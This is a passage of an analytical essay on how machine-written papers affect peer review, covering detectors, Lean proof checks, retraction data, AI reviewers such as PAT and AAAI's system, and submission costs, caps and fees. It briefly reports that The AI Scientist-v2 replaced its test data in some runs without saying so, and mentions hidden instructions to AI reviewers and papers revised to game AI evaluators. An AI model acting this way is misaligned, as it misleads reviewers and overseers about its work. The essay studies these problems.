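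Suppose an author has an AI system run real experiments and write the paper, then reads the draft, corrects the errors and looks up every reference. ICML's markers would not apply, since they test reviews, not submissions. A reference search would find no problems, and an audit of the code and logs should find few. VOLM might give the paper a high score, because the experiments produced facts that a model could not have supplied from the topic alone.

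Whether this is a failure depends on the venue's rule. ICLR asks only for disclosure, so a reference search that lets the paper through has worked as intended. A venue that bans machine-written text, as the NeurIPS position paper track does, can't enforce the ban with targeted checks and still depends on detectors, declarations and drafts.

Targeted checks work best against authors who submit a model's output unread, and there are evidently many of them now. But authors can use the same software as conferences to find invented references before they submit, and an AI system that writes papers can run it automatically. If this became common, reference checks would still improve bibliographies but would screen out fewer machine-written papers.

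## Would a perfect detector keep unsound papers out?

With a perfect detector, reviewers would still have to find out which papers were sound. Knowing whether a model wrote a paper would help them only as far as authorship predicts soundness, and at present the two seem only weakly linked. A venue that rejected every AI-written paper would turn away some correct results and still be left with most of its unsound submissions.

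### Correct papers by a machine

Mathematics has the clearest examples, because a proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372, the model solved 63% completely and special cases of another 27%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, an amount within reach of any subscriber.

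OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level. Those 17 are about 2% of the release. A perfect detector would have flagged all 722 manuscripts, so it would not have helped find the three that were withdrawn.

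About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, this check confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the theorem in the paper.

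The post illustrates the problem using Fermat's Last Theorem, under which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it. An error that made the statement too narrow would be harder to notice. If the code covered only numbers below 100, it could have a valid proof that fell far short of the theorem.

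For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that have Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one case the paper proves Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the code covers only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not presented these files as complete, and Xena suggests that the company published some of them before finishing them. A reader who knows Lean can usually compare a statement with a paper quickly, unless the theorem's definitions alone take thousands of lines of code.

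Lean can check a proof whether a person or a model wrote the paper. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026), a mathematician who verifies his own work, explains how anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can do the same for their papers. A journal could therefore ask every author for a Lean proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are broadly optimistic about AI's role but warn that translating everything into Lean in a hurry would probably do lasting damage. A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a theorem is interesting.

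No check on experiments is as decisive. Auditing code and logs comes closest, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) points out that a program can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm.

### Unsound papers by people

Peer review let through many unsound papers before chatbots existed. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) starts from 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release. People must have written nearly all of them, so a perfect detector would have let them through. The researchers found 12,651 of these papers in a large collection of text for training AI and categorized the reasons given in the retraction notices.

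| Reason in the notice | Share of the 12,651 papers |
| --- | --- |
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% |
| Paper mill or manipulated peer review | 22% |
| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% |
| Plagiarism | 11% |
| Duplicate publication | 10% |
| Falsified or fabricated data | 7% |

(A notice can give several reasons or none of these. A paper mill is a business that sells ready-made papers to people who need publications.)

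Catching such papers late does limited good. In a separate sample of 400 papers, all retracted at least two years earlier, 53% were cited a year or more after the retraction. Of 24 such citations examined closely, none mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

Most faulty papers are presumably never retracted, so we can't use retractions to estimate how common unsound papers are. Retractions do show what kinds of fault a test of authorship would miss. Such a test would catch some papers from paper mills. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) reports that mills are expanding their output with generative AI, so a perfect detector would catch more of their papers today than in 2020.

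### Does machine text predict a weak paper?

The best data come from Organization Science, a management journal. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, along with 10,389 reviews, and ran Pangram on the abstracts. In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, those whose abstracts scored above 70% also scored high in every section, so the abstract is a reasonable guide to the paper on average.

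The table shows what happened to papers that arrived after ChatGPT's release.

| Pangram score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Rejected after review | Invited to revise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 1,204 (44%) | 1,124 | 329 (12%) |
| 15–30% | 771 | 300 (39%) | 312 | 101 (13%) |
| 30–70% | 717 | 407 (57%) | 222 | 40 (6%) |
| Above 70% | 473 | 329 (70%) | 83 | 15 (3%) |

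The pattern is clear above 30%, but the last column makes it look stronger than it is, because the heavily AI-written papers are mostly recent and 46 of the 144 that went to reviewers had no decision yet. Among reviewed papers with a decision, the journal invited revisions for 15% in the last row and 23% in the first.

If Pangram's scores are close to the truth, these figures give a rough estimate of what a perfect detector would have achieved. Rejecting all 473 papers in the last row unread would have removed 412 of the 3,981 papers the journal rejected anyway (about 10%). Its reviewers would have had 144 fewer papers out of 2,475 (6%). The journal would also have lost 15 of the 485 papers it thought worth revising. With the cut-off at 30%, it would have removed 26% of the papers it eventually rejected and lost 11% of those it thought worth revising.

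The journal rejected 85% of the papers in the first row, so weak human-written papers still made up most of its work. The gate would save more work now, because the share of heavily AI-written papers has grown since 2022. But editors were already rejecting most of these papers before review. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors mostly judged the papers poor without recognising the text as machine-written.

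### What the correlation leaves open

AI text could be linked to rejection in at least three ways. Relying on a model could make papers worse. Authors with weak papers could be more likely to rely on a model. Or editors and reviewers could mark down otherwise fine papers because they dislike the prose. AI authorship is good evidence about a paper's soundness only if one of the first two explanations dominates.

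Gartenberg and colleagues controlled for readability, the editor, the date and whether all the authors worked in countries where English is not the main language. A fully machine-written abstract still went with a desk-rejection rate about 19 percentage points higher. When they compared papers by the same author, however, the AI score no longer had a significant effect on decisions. This suggests that heavy AI use is more common among authors whose papers do badly anyway. But the same-author comparison is only weak evidence that AI use itself has no effect, because few authors will have submitted papers both with and without heavy AI use.

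Teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language had a desk-rejection rate about 32 points higher than other teams. Using AI did not narrow the gap, even though these teams might expect the most help from a model.

The findings on prose are also less simple than they look. The main measure was Flesch Reading Ease, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

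Adding one syllable to every tenth word lowers the readability score by about 8.5 points. Between January 2021 and January 2026, the average abstract's score fell by 1.28 standard deviations, and heavily AI-written submissions account for nearly all of the decline. But AI text did better on other measures, with less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail. None of these measures is a good test of whether a regression is valid.

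Part of the link between AI scores and long words may come from the detector. In Karr and colleagues' tests on published abstracts, Pangram tended to give higher scores to text with many long words. This tendency can't explain the whole decline in readability, because average readability was stable from 2013 until ChatGPT appeared and then fell sharply. But it could make the difference between human and AI prose look somewhat larger than it is.

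The chairs of an ICML 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks work internally, also used Pangram and found a similar pattern among its 801 submissions. More than 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as its best, had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged. Rejected papers had more AI text than accepted ones, and desk-rejected papers had the most.

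The last of these results partly follows from the procedure. The chairs used Pangram and a search for invented references to choose which abstracts to examine for desk rejection. They rejected 59 papers, and only after a person had found an incomprehensible abstract or serious fabrication in the references. Even so, papers with a high Pangram score were more likely to be examined, and so to be rejected.

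The spotlight result is more informative, but it measures what reviewers liked. Strong research groups may write their own papers because they have the skill to, and reviewers may lose patience with prose that sounds like a chatbot. The chairs often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. An abstract that unclear is a good reason to reject a paper, even if the experiments were sound.

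To separate these explanations, a venue could take a set of human-written papers, have a model rewrite half of them without changing the content, and send them all to reviewers who do not know which are which. Any difference in scores would be due to the prose. Neither the journal nor the workshop did this, and the result would probably change as models learn to write better.

### Papers that got past human reviewers

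AI-written papers can persuade reviewers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* describes a manuscript by The AI Scientist-v2 that scored above the average acceptance threshold for human papers at an ICLR workshop. The system had formed the hypothesis, run the experiments and written the paper. Luo and colleagues later found that the same system replaced its test data in some runs and did not report this in the paper. The workshop manuscript may not have had this kind of fault, but reviewers who saw only the finished paper would have had little chance of noticing it.

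Some weak papers are also published elsewhere after rejection. Gartenberg and colleagues searched for the papers that Organization Science had turned down and found 1.9% of the heavily AI-written ones in other journals, compared with 0.8% of those with little AI text. None of the heavily AI-written ones had appeared in a selective journal. The higher rate is based on only about eight papers, and many of the others are probably still under review elsewhere, so the difference is a hint at most. It does fit the idea that screening at one journal would partly move the problem to others.

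Reviewers might look harder if they knew that a model had written a paper. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six automated research systems the specifications of eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 and asked for complete manuscripts. Three experienced reviewers then read each of the ten manuscripts that an automated review had accepted, knowing that a model had written them. They mostly recommended rejection, and they reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations.

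This is the strongest argument that a perfect detector would help review, because the detector would direct suspicion to the right papers. But the study had no human-written papers for comparison. Reviewers given a box to tick for fabricated or unsupported claims would tick it for some human-written papers too, and the retraction records suggest they would be right to. The systems also ran on models from the time of GPT-4o, and current ones would probably do better.

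Lack of time limits reviewers more than lack of suspicion does. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, note that checking a dense proof line by line can take a reviewer days. Reviewers rarely check every proof in submissions to STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. An error can therefore survive review at a strong venue even when nobody has used a model.

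### Early tests of AI reviewers

If reviewers are short of time, a model could read every paper instead. The first tests of this idea went badly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 manuscripts with 91 known errors, of which 59 had led to published corrections and 32 to retractions. They included 37 faulty equations or proofs and 27 duplicated figures. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors.

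Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested a narrower skill, which was whether automatic reviewers notice faulty reasoning. They call a paper sound if its results support its conclusions and its conclusions support its main finding. They took 133 accepted papers and had a model break one of these links with a small edit. One edit changed a claim to beat certain earlier methods into a claim to beat all existing models. Another changed a score of 0.907 to 0.807 and left the conclusions as they were. They made 391 such versions, plus 540 control versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling or extra white space.

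Twelve AI reviewers then reviewed the originals and the edited versions. Dycke and Gurevych compared the overall score, the share of positive comments and the number of comments about soundness. The damaging edits did not change any of these measures significantly more than the harmless edits did for any of the twelve reviewers. To check that the test could detect a reaction, they simulated a reviewer who mentioned the planted flaw and lowered the score a little, and the difference was obvious.

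This striking result overstates the problem in two respects. First, some edits were minor, and the three experts who checked a sample often disagreed about whether an edit had damaged the paper's soundness. Second, people also overlook exaggerated claims, and Dycke and Gurevych did not give the edited papers to human reviewers, so an AI reviewer that failed this test may have done no worse than a tired human reviewer would have.

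AI reviewers can also be too generous. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using the conference's own guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and the two strongest, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. Verma contrasts this with the conference's real acceptance rate of less than 25%. That comparison is fair only if the 137 papers were typical of all submissions, and public collections of manuscripts can easily contain a larger share of accepted papers. Even with such a skewed sample, a reviewer that accepts nearly every paper would be useless for screening.

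The automated review in MLReplicate was stricter. Three AI reviewers accepted 10 of 37 papers (27%), which is about ICLR's acceptance rate. But at least one accepted paper came from CycleResearcher, a system that writes papers without running experiments. That paper may not have needed any, since two of the eight source papers were position papers. The AI and human reviewers agreed only weakly on overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.29. They agreed much better on soundness, at 0.77, though ten papers are too few to rely on either figure.

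### Newer results, and the case for extra capacity

AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then. Jayaram and colleagues, who built Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), tested it on 26 SPOT papers containing 29 errors in equations or proofs. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors, or 55.2%. PAT, using the same model, found 26, or 89.7%.

PAT divides a paper into sections by theme and gives the harder ones more computing power. Separate AI agents then check each section with access to the whole paper, and a final agent combines their reports and searches the web to catch theorems or references that do not exist. In one paper, the single-request check missed a false claim about a class of mathematical spaces, but PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

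Part of the jump from 21.1% to 89.7% comes from changes to the test. The newer test left out duplicated figures and accepted any description equivalent to the known error, while the original required close matches. Gemini's training data may also have included some of the corrections. Still, a tool that finds most of the errors behind real retractions could clearly help reviewers.

The test does not measure how often PAT reports errors that aren't there, since every paper in it had a known fault. To show why this matters, Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists 10 possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. A person would have to check about 100 suggestions to find it. In trials before the 2026 STOC and ICML submission deadlines, 56% of STOC authors and 65% of ICML authors who answered a survey thought the feedback mostly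 or entirely factual. The rest evidently had to sort real problems from false ones.

The same trials suggest how many faults a tool like this could catch. PAT reviewed over 4,700 papers that authors were about to submit. At ICML, 35% of the 733 authors who answered said that it had found a significant theoretical gap that took more than an hour to fix, as did 12% of 124 at STOC. That makes about 270 authors. Even if nobody else's paper had a serious gap, PAT would have found one in up to 6% of the papers. A detector would not have picked out any of these gaps.

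Conferences have also tried AI reviews in their formal process. AAAI, another large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours. If a careful review takes a person four hours, writing that many would take about 92,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 46 people.

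In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Verma adds that about one in seven of the reviewers and chairs who answered said an AI review had changed their evaluation, while more than half said it had not. About half agreed that the AI reviews found problems people would have missed, but respondents also thought the AI reviews exaggerated minor ones.

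Popularity is weak evidence of accuracy. Wang and colleagues warn that reviews can be helpful or resemble human ones without being reliable. The AAAI team also planted errors in published papers and found that their system caught significantly more of them than a plain language model did. That is better evidence, although planted errors may be easier to find than the ones authors make.

The main argument for AI reviewers is that they add capacity. Organization Science had to increase its deputy editors from six to eleven and roughly double its 30 senior editors to keep up with submissions. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, in the journal Management Science, proposes using a language model as a trained first reviewer that follows a fixed structure. An AI review that finds half of the serious errors would be a clear gain if added to the human reviews. It could be a loss if it replaced one of them,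 or if the human reviewers read less carefully because a machine had already checked the paper.

The editor-in-chief of Organization Science takes a more radical view in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*. The editor thinks that how to adjust peer review to AI is the wrong question, and that journals should design a new process for evaluating research from scratch.

A venue would also need to correct for AI reviewers' habits. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for differences between reviewers, and found that reviews with more AI text focused more on theory and less on data, where many faults in an empirical paper would be. At the interpretability workshop, 24 heavily AI-written papers received both an AI-written and a human-written review, and the AI-written reviews gave recommendation scores 1.38 points higher on average.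 More lenient reviewers may explain this gap, as with the similar pattern at ICLR, but a venue that let AI reviewers decide could favour the papers a perfect detector would exclude.

Authors can adapt to an AI reviewer, as they can to a detector. Wang and colleagues cite manuscripts with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, and experiments in which authors' systems repeatedly revised a paper until an AI evaluator rated it more highly, though its evidence was no better. An AI reviewer that does well on a fixed set of papers may therefore do worse once authors can consult it before submitting. The danger is greatest when the reviewer gives a score, because authors can raise it by rewording. PAT lists specific errors instead of giving scores or rankings, and fixing a real error improves the paper.

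## How do the costs and rewards of submitting limit what detection can do?

Detectors, reference checks and AI reviewers all deal with papers that have already been submitted. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, build a theory of journals on the author's decision to submit. Authors submit a paper if the value of publishing it, multiplied by the chance of acceptance, exceeds the cost of submitting. Language models have lowered that cost, and detection is one way to raise it again.

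### When is a paper worth submitting?

With a detector and a penalty added, an author gains from submitting if

p(1 − d)V − dS − c > 0

Here p is the chance that the venue accepts the paper if it does not catch the author breaking its rules on AI, and d is the chance that it does catch them. V is the value of an acceptance to the author, c is the cost of producing the paper, and S is the penalty, such as a ban. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of acceptance at which submitting pays, which I will call the bar:

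p > (c + dS) / ((1 − d)V)

Set V at 100, so that every other quantity is a percentage of what an acceptance is worth.

| Situation | c | d | S | Bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the paper takes real work | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A language model writes it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| The same, with a detector but no penalty | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.014 |
| The same, with a detector and a penalty | 1 | 0.3 | 50 | 0.23 |
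| The same, after authors adapt | 1 | 0.04 | 50 | 0.03 |
| No detector, but a charge of 10 per submission | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

Most of these values are only illustrative, but the 0.04 is roughly what commercial detectors achieved on humanized abstracts in Karr and colleagues' test.

If a paper costs 20 to produce, an author with a 3% chance of acceptance would not submit it. If it costs 1, the same author could submit 50 such papers at a total cost of 50 and expect an average of 1.5 acceptances, worth 150 in total. Detection without a penalty hardly changes this, because a caught author loses only a small chance of acceptance. A penalty of 50 adds an expected cost of 15 to each submission, which is 15 times the cost of producing the paper. If adaptation cuts the detection rate d to 0.04, the expected penalty falls to 2.

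The detection rate of 0.3 may be unfair to detectors, which catch far more unedited text. If a venue caught 95% of machine-written papers, the bar would return to 0.20 without any penalty, and with a penalty of 50 no such paper would be worth submitting. Detection can therefore work very well against authors who do nothing to hide their use of a model. The charge of 10 is less powerful than that, but it does not depend on knowing who wrote the paper, so a humanizer cannot weaken it. (It need not be money. A duty to review, or the loss of one of a few permitted submissions, also makes a submission costly.)

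### What the honest author risks

The same condition applies to an author who follows the rules, with the false positive rate in place of d. If their paper cost 20 and has a 27% chance of acceptance, about ICLR's rate in 2026, their expected gain without a detector is 27 − 20 = 7. The table shows how much of that gain remains when the penalty is 50.

| Chance of a wrongful flag | Expected gain |
| --- | --- |
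| 0.02%, Pangram's rate on old PNAS abstracts | 7.0 |
| 1% | 6.2 |
| 3.1%, Pangram's rate on carefully polished reviews | 4.6 |
| 15% | −4.6 |

A false positive rate of 1% barely lowers this author's expected gain from submitting, but at 15% the author should expect to lose by submitting. The break-even rate is about 9%. Detectors stay far below that on text that people wrote alone, but they flagged a much larger share of the abstracts that Karr and colleagues had a model rework. Karr and colleagues conclude that authors who edit honestly with AI currently run a higher risk of sanctions than those who evade detection with a humanizer. If so, authors who use a model within the rules have a reason to buy a humanizer too.

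A submission charge can also hurt the honest author. Adding 10 to a cost of 20 turns the gain of 7 into a loss of 3, which hurts the author more than a good detector would. The most this author could pay without an expected loss is 7, and that charge would set the bar for machine-written papers at only 0.08. This calculation somewhat overstates the harm, because most of the 20 pays for research that has other uses, and the author has already spent it by the time the paper is ready. The author then chooses between paying 10 and giving up an expected 27. But a researcher who foresees the charge might still choose a different project or venue.

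### Who pays for the reviews?

The author's calculation leaves out the reviewers' time. ICLR received 3.9 reviews per submission in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) puts a full review at two hours, so each submission takes nearly eight hours of reviewing. The author with 50 cheap papers would take up about 390 hours of reviewers' time, or ten weeks of full-time work, to gain one or two acceptances.

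Authors aren't charged for reviewers' time, because reviewing is mostly unpaid. Bruno, a professor of radiology writing on the Scholarly Kitchen blog, points out that reviewing competes with researchers' core duties and earns them almost nothing, while universities reward them for publishing. Bergstrom and Gross add that journals overuse reviewers. A journal gets the full benefit of each review it requests, but tiring reviewers out harms all the journals that share them. Each journal therefore desk-rejects fewer papers than would be best for all of them together.

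Peer review was under strain before AI generation had its full effect. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites industry data in which researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled. These figures suggest that researchers agreed to at least as many reviews as before, but editors had to send between four and five invitations to get one acceptance, up from between two and three in 2018.

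Reviewers at ICLR 2026 wrote about 4.2 reviews each. If submissions doubled and each still received 3.9 reviews, each reviewer's load would depend on how many new reviewers the extra submissions brought in.

| If submissions double to 39,050 | Reviews per existing reviewer | Hours at two per review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new reviewers | 8.4 | 17 |
| The pool grows by 18%, as it did from 2025 to 2026 | 7.1 | 14 |
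| Every additional paper brings someone who writes three reviews | 5.2 | 10 |

The last row reflects a rule in ICLR's 2026 guidelines that every submission needed an author registered to review at least three papers. The row is a best case, partly because one author could fulfil the duty for several papers. An author with 20 submissions who reviewed only six papers, ICLR's minimum for prolific authors, would use about 78 reviews and supply six. A team was also exempt if none of its members had published at a comparable venue, so newcomers who submit generated papers might supply no reviews.

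Overloaded reviewers also make more mistakes, which changes p. Suppose a weak paper has a 2% chance of acceptance when reviewers read carefully and a 4% chance when they are in a hurry. With the bar at 0.03, the paper is worth submitting only in the second case. Bergstrom and Gross describe a feedback loop in which more submissions make reviews less accurate, and less accurate reviews attract more submissions. They also expect reviews to stay noisy for a while after a surge and keep drawing in extra papers.

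### Polished prose as a lost signal

Writing well used to take time, so good prose suggested that an author had put effort into a paper. Economists call this a costly signal. Such a signal helps an editor sort papers only if it is harder to produce for a weak paper than for a strong one.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether the signal still works. The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which covers the social sciences. They estimated from each abstract whether a language model had helped to write it. For preprints posted since 2023, they compared the complexity of the writing, based on the Flesch formula, with whether the paper had appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024.

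More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of model use, but a lower chance among model-assisted papers. The pattern was the same on all three servers, and again when Kusumegi and colleagues replaced publication with reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. An editor who doesn't know whether a paper was model-assisted can no longer infer much from complex prose. A reliable detector would let the editor interpret it correctly, which is a modest argument for detection.

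The study does not establish that using a model caused the weaker results, and it predates the models that can carry out research. Complexity is also an odd measure of good writing, since a clear paper may score low on it. First impressions still have some use, and editors at Organization Science turned away most heavily AI-written papers before review.

Kusumegi and colleagues' results also suggest how much easier writing papers has become. After authors first showed signs of using a model, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN relative to similar authors who showed none. The increase was generally largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, up to 89%. Many of them had presumably needed more effort than others to write in English. Part of the growth in submissions therefore comes from people who used to find it too hard to write up good papers,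 and a venue that simply made writing as hard as before would lose those papers as well.

Achim's model of peer review shows what editors might do without the signal. Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious the paper looks. When ambitious papers were hard to produce, it wasn't worthwhile for weaker researchers to imitate stronger ones. As these papers get easier to produce, the editor has to demand ever more ambitious ones to tell the two groups apart, and reviewers have to check the extra material. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and can decline, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers then volunteer less time, because each hour achieves less. Achim cites evidence of a similar loss in hiring, where employers became worse at identifying strong applicants once AI could tailor job applications.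 But Achim also cites a model by Cetemen and Ozdenoren in which strong candidates can still distinguish themselves, at a higher cost.

Reviewers could respond by giving less weight to polish. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model authors who divide their effort between a paper's substance and its presentation. In the model, a journal encourages substantive work only if its reviewers' reward for presentation, relative to substance, stays below a certain limit, and that limit falls as presentation takes less effort. Reviewing habits that were harmless in 2020 could therefore be harmful now. In an experiment they cite, economists rated working papers more highly after language editing, which suggests that reviewers do reward presentation. But editing can also make a contribution easier to see, and reviewers who ignored presentation altogether would lose that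 benefit.

### Detection as deterrence

The strongest reply to the incentive argument is that incentives depend on detection. In the submission condition, the penalty appears only in the term dS, so a penalty for something nobody can detect has no effect.

Disclosure rules show what happens when d is close to zero. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy, which nearly always required authors to disclose AI use. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI to write. In early 2025, about 40 papers had statistical signs of AI text for every one that disclosed it. Authors may not know what they have to declare, and some policies may be recent, but a rule that hardly anyone follows or enforces is unlikely to change what authors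 do.

A better detector allows a milder penalty. To bring the bar back to 0.20 for papers that cost 1, a venue that catches 30% of them needs a penalty of about 43. A venue that catches 4% needs a penalty of about 455, more than the value of four acceptances. With a penalty that severe, the honest author from the earlier example would stop submitting once the false positive rate passed 1.5%, and an author whose permitted polishing carried a 3.1% risk of a false positive would lose 8 on average by submitting. A harsh penalty can therefore make up for a weak detector only if the venue almost never accuses the wrong people.

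A severe penalty is easier to justify for faults that people can confirm, such as invented references. But authors who check their references would almost never be caught this way, so the penalty would not deter them.

A charge can help protect a venue if its detector stops working. While the detector catches 30% of machine-written papers, a penalty of 43 alone and a penalty of 25 plus a charge of 5 both set the bar at about 0.20. If authors adapt and the detector catches only 4%, the bar falls to 0.03 with the penalty alone and to 0.07 with the combination. The drawback is that honest authors pay the 5 every time, whether or not the detector works.

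Detection can also be useful without deterring anyone. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a model of AI-written reviews, treats it purely as a filter that discards some of the bad reports after reviewers have made their choices. Similarly, a detector that caught 30% of machine-written submissions would save reviewers 30% of the work those submissions cause, even if just as many arrived the next year. Detection can deter authors only if they know about the detector and the penalty before they decide what to submit. The NeurIPS position paper chairs published their thresholds too late for that, so any deterrent effect would have to come in later years.

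### Do authors really calculate like this?

The condition assumes that authors know their chances of acceptance, and many do not. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey at a major computer science conference where the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, while the actual rate was about 25%. If authors overestimate their chances by that factor, a bar of 0.23 stops only papers whose true chance is below about 0.08.

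Lawford argues that a cap on submissions avoids this problem because authors only have to know which of their papers are best. They seem to be fairly good at that. At ICML, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Suppose an author may submit K papers out of M candidates whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average value of the papers submitted is then

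1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1))

If paper quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a venue caps each author at two submissions, the best two papers average 0.63 for an author with three candidates and 0.86 for one with ten. Easier generation then gives authors more papers to choose from without giving reviewers more to read. This only works if authors can judge their papers, and someone who has generated 50 without understanding them may not be able to. A cap also holds back an author who has five excellent papers. Fees do not have that drawback, but as authors produce more candidates, a venue has to keep raising the fee to hold the number of submissions steady. The fee can eventually shut out authors with little money. Some venues have recently introduced caps or fees.

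Another simplification is that the author submits only once. A rejected paper usually goes to another journal, and resubmitting takes little work because the paper already exists. A paper with a 5% chance at each of ten similar journals has a 40% chance of acceptance somewhere. On average, it would be submitted eight times and, at three reviews each, use 24 reviews. Fourie (2026) concludes in *The Price of Submission* that fees reduce the total demand for reviewers only if authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that ask for fewer reviews. The same should be true of detection, since a paper that one venue desk-rejects may still be sent to reviewers at the next.

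V can also change, but venues have little control over it. Gartenberg and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, AI-heavy submissions grew more from business schools that had earlier shifted their publishing towards a list of ranked journals. They read this as a response to incentives, though they call their measure of incentives noisy. In *Detection tools won't save the scholarly record from the AI paper avalanche*, Al-Hashimi regards detection as an arms race. He wants universities to stop setting fixed publication targets for doctoral students and to promote people for the quality of their work, and he wants stricter sanctions as well.

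The effect of reducing V would depend on how universities did it. If every acceptance were worth 50 instead of 100, the bar would rise only to 0.02 for papers that cost 1, but to 0.40 for papers that cost 20. The honest author with a 27% chance would give up, while the bulk submitter would be barely affected. If universities instead counted only a researcher's best few papers, a first good paper would keep its value, but a tenth might be worth only 10, which would raise the bar for a paper that costs 1 to 0.10.

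V could also fall without anyone intending it. Bichler and Gopal point out that a journal's endorsement is worth less if more of the papers it endorses are worthless. In the example, the honest author stops submitting once V drops below 74, but a cheap paper is still worth submitting at that value even with a 1.4% chance of acceptance. As careful authors leave, the remaining submissions get worse, and the endorsement loses more of its value. Bichler and Gopal show that this decline can reach a tipping point where participation suddenly collapses.

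Finally, penalising AI text rests on the assumption that papers produced with little effort are the bad ones. Bichler and Gopal distinguish flawed papers from valid but unimportant ones, which an automated system can produce by running real experiments. They cite an experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study. In blind comparisons, the studies scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour and lower on novelty and significance. Such papers would pass validity checks, and a venue that allows disclosed AI use has no rule under which to punish their authors. Reviewers would still have to spend hours deciding whether each one mattered. A charge or cap on submissions applies to these papers as well as to fabricated ones, and encourages authors to consider whether a paper is worth a reviewer's time before submitting it.

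## Which rules on submission and review have been tried, and what did they change?

In recent years, preprint servers and conferences have capped submissions, refused some types of paper, required authors to review papers, and charged fees. Journals have mostly asked authors to declare their use of AI. Few of these venues have published figures showing what changed. Wang and colleagues caution that a rule may not deter anyone, and that it can shift work and risk onto other people.

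### Two papers a month at arXiv

arXiv's volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not peer-review it. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit two new papers per calendar month, whatever the field, and have at most three active submissions at a time. The limit of three dates from 2024, according to 闻乐 (2026), who writes for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Papers that the moderators reject count towards the two, because they have already taken up moderators' time. Revised versions of a paper already on arXiv come under a separate limit.

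| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
| --- | --- |
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, with the cap in force | 42,152 |

(The figure for September 2025 comes from Data & Society, a research institute, and the one for October 2026 from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). arXiv published the others.)

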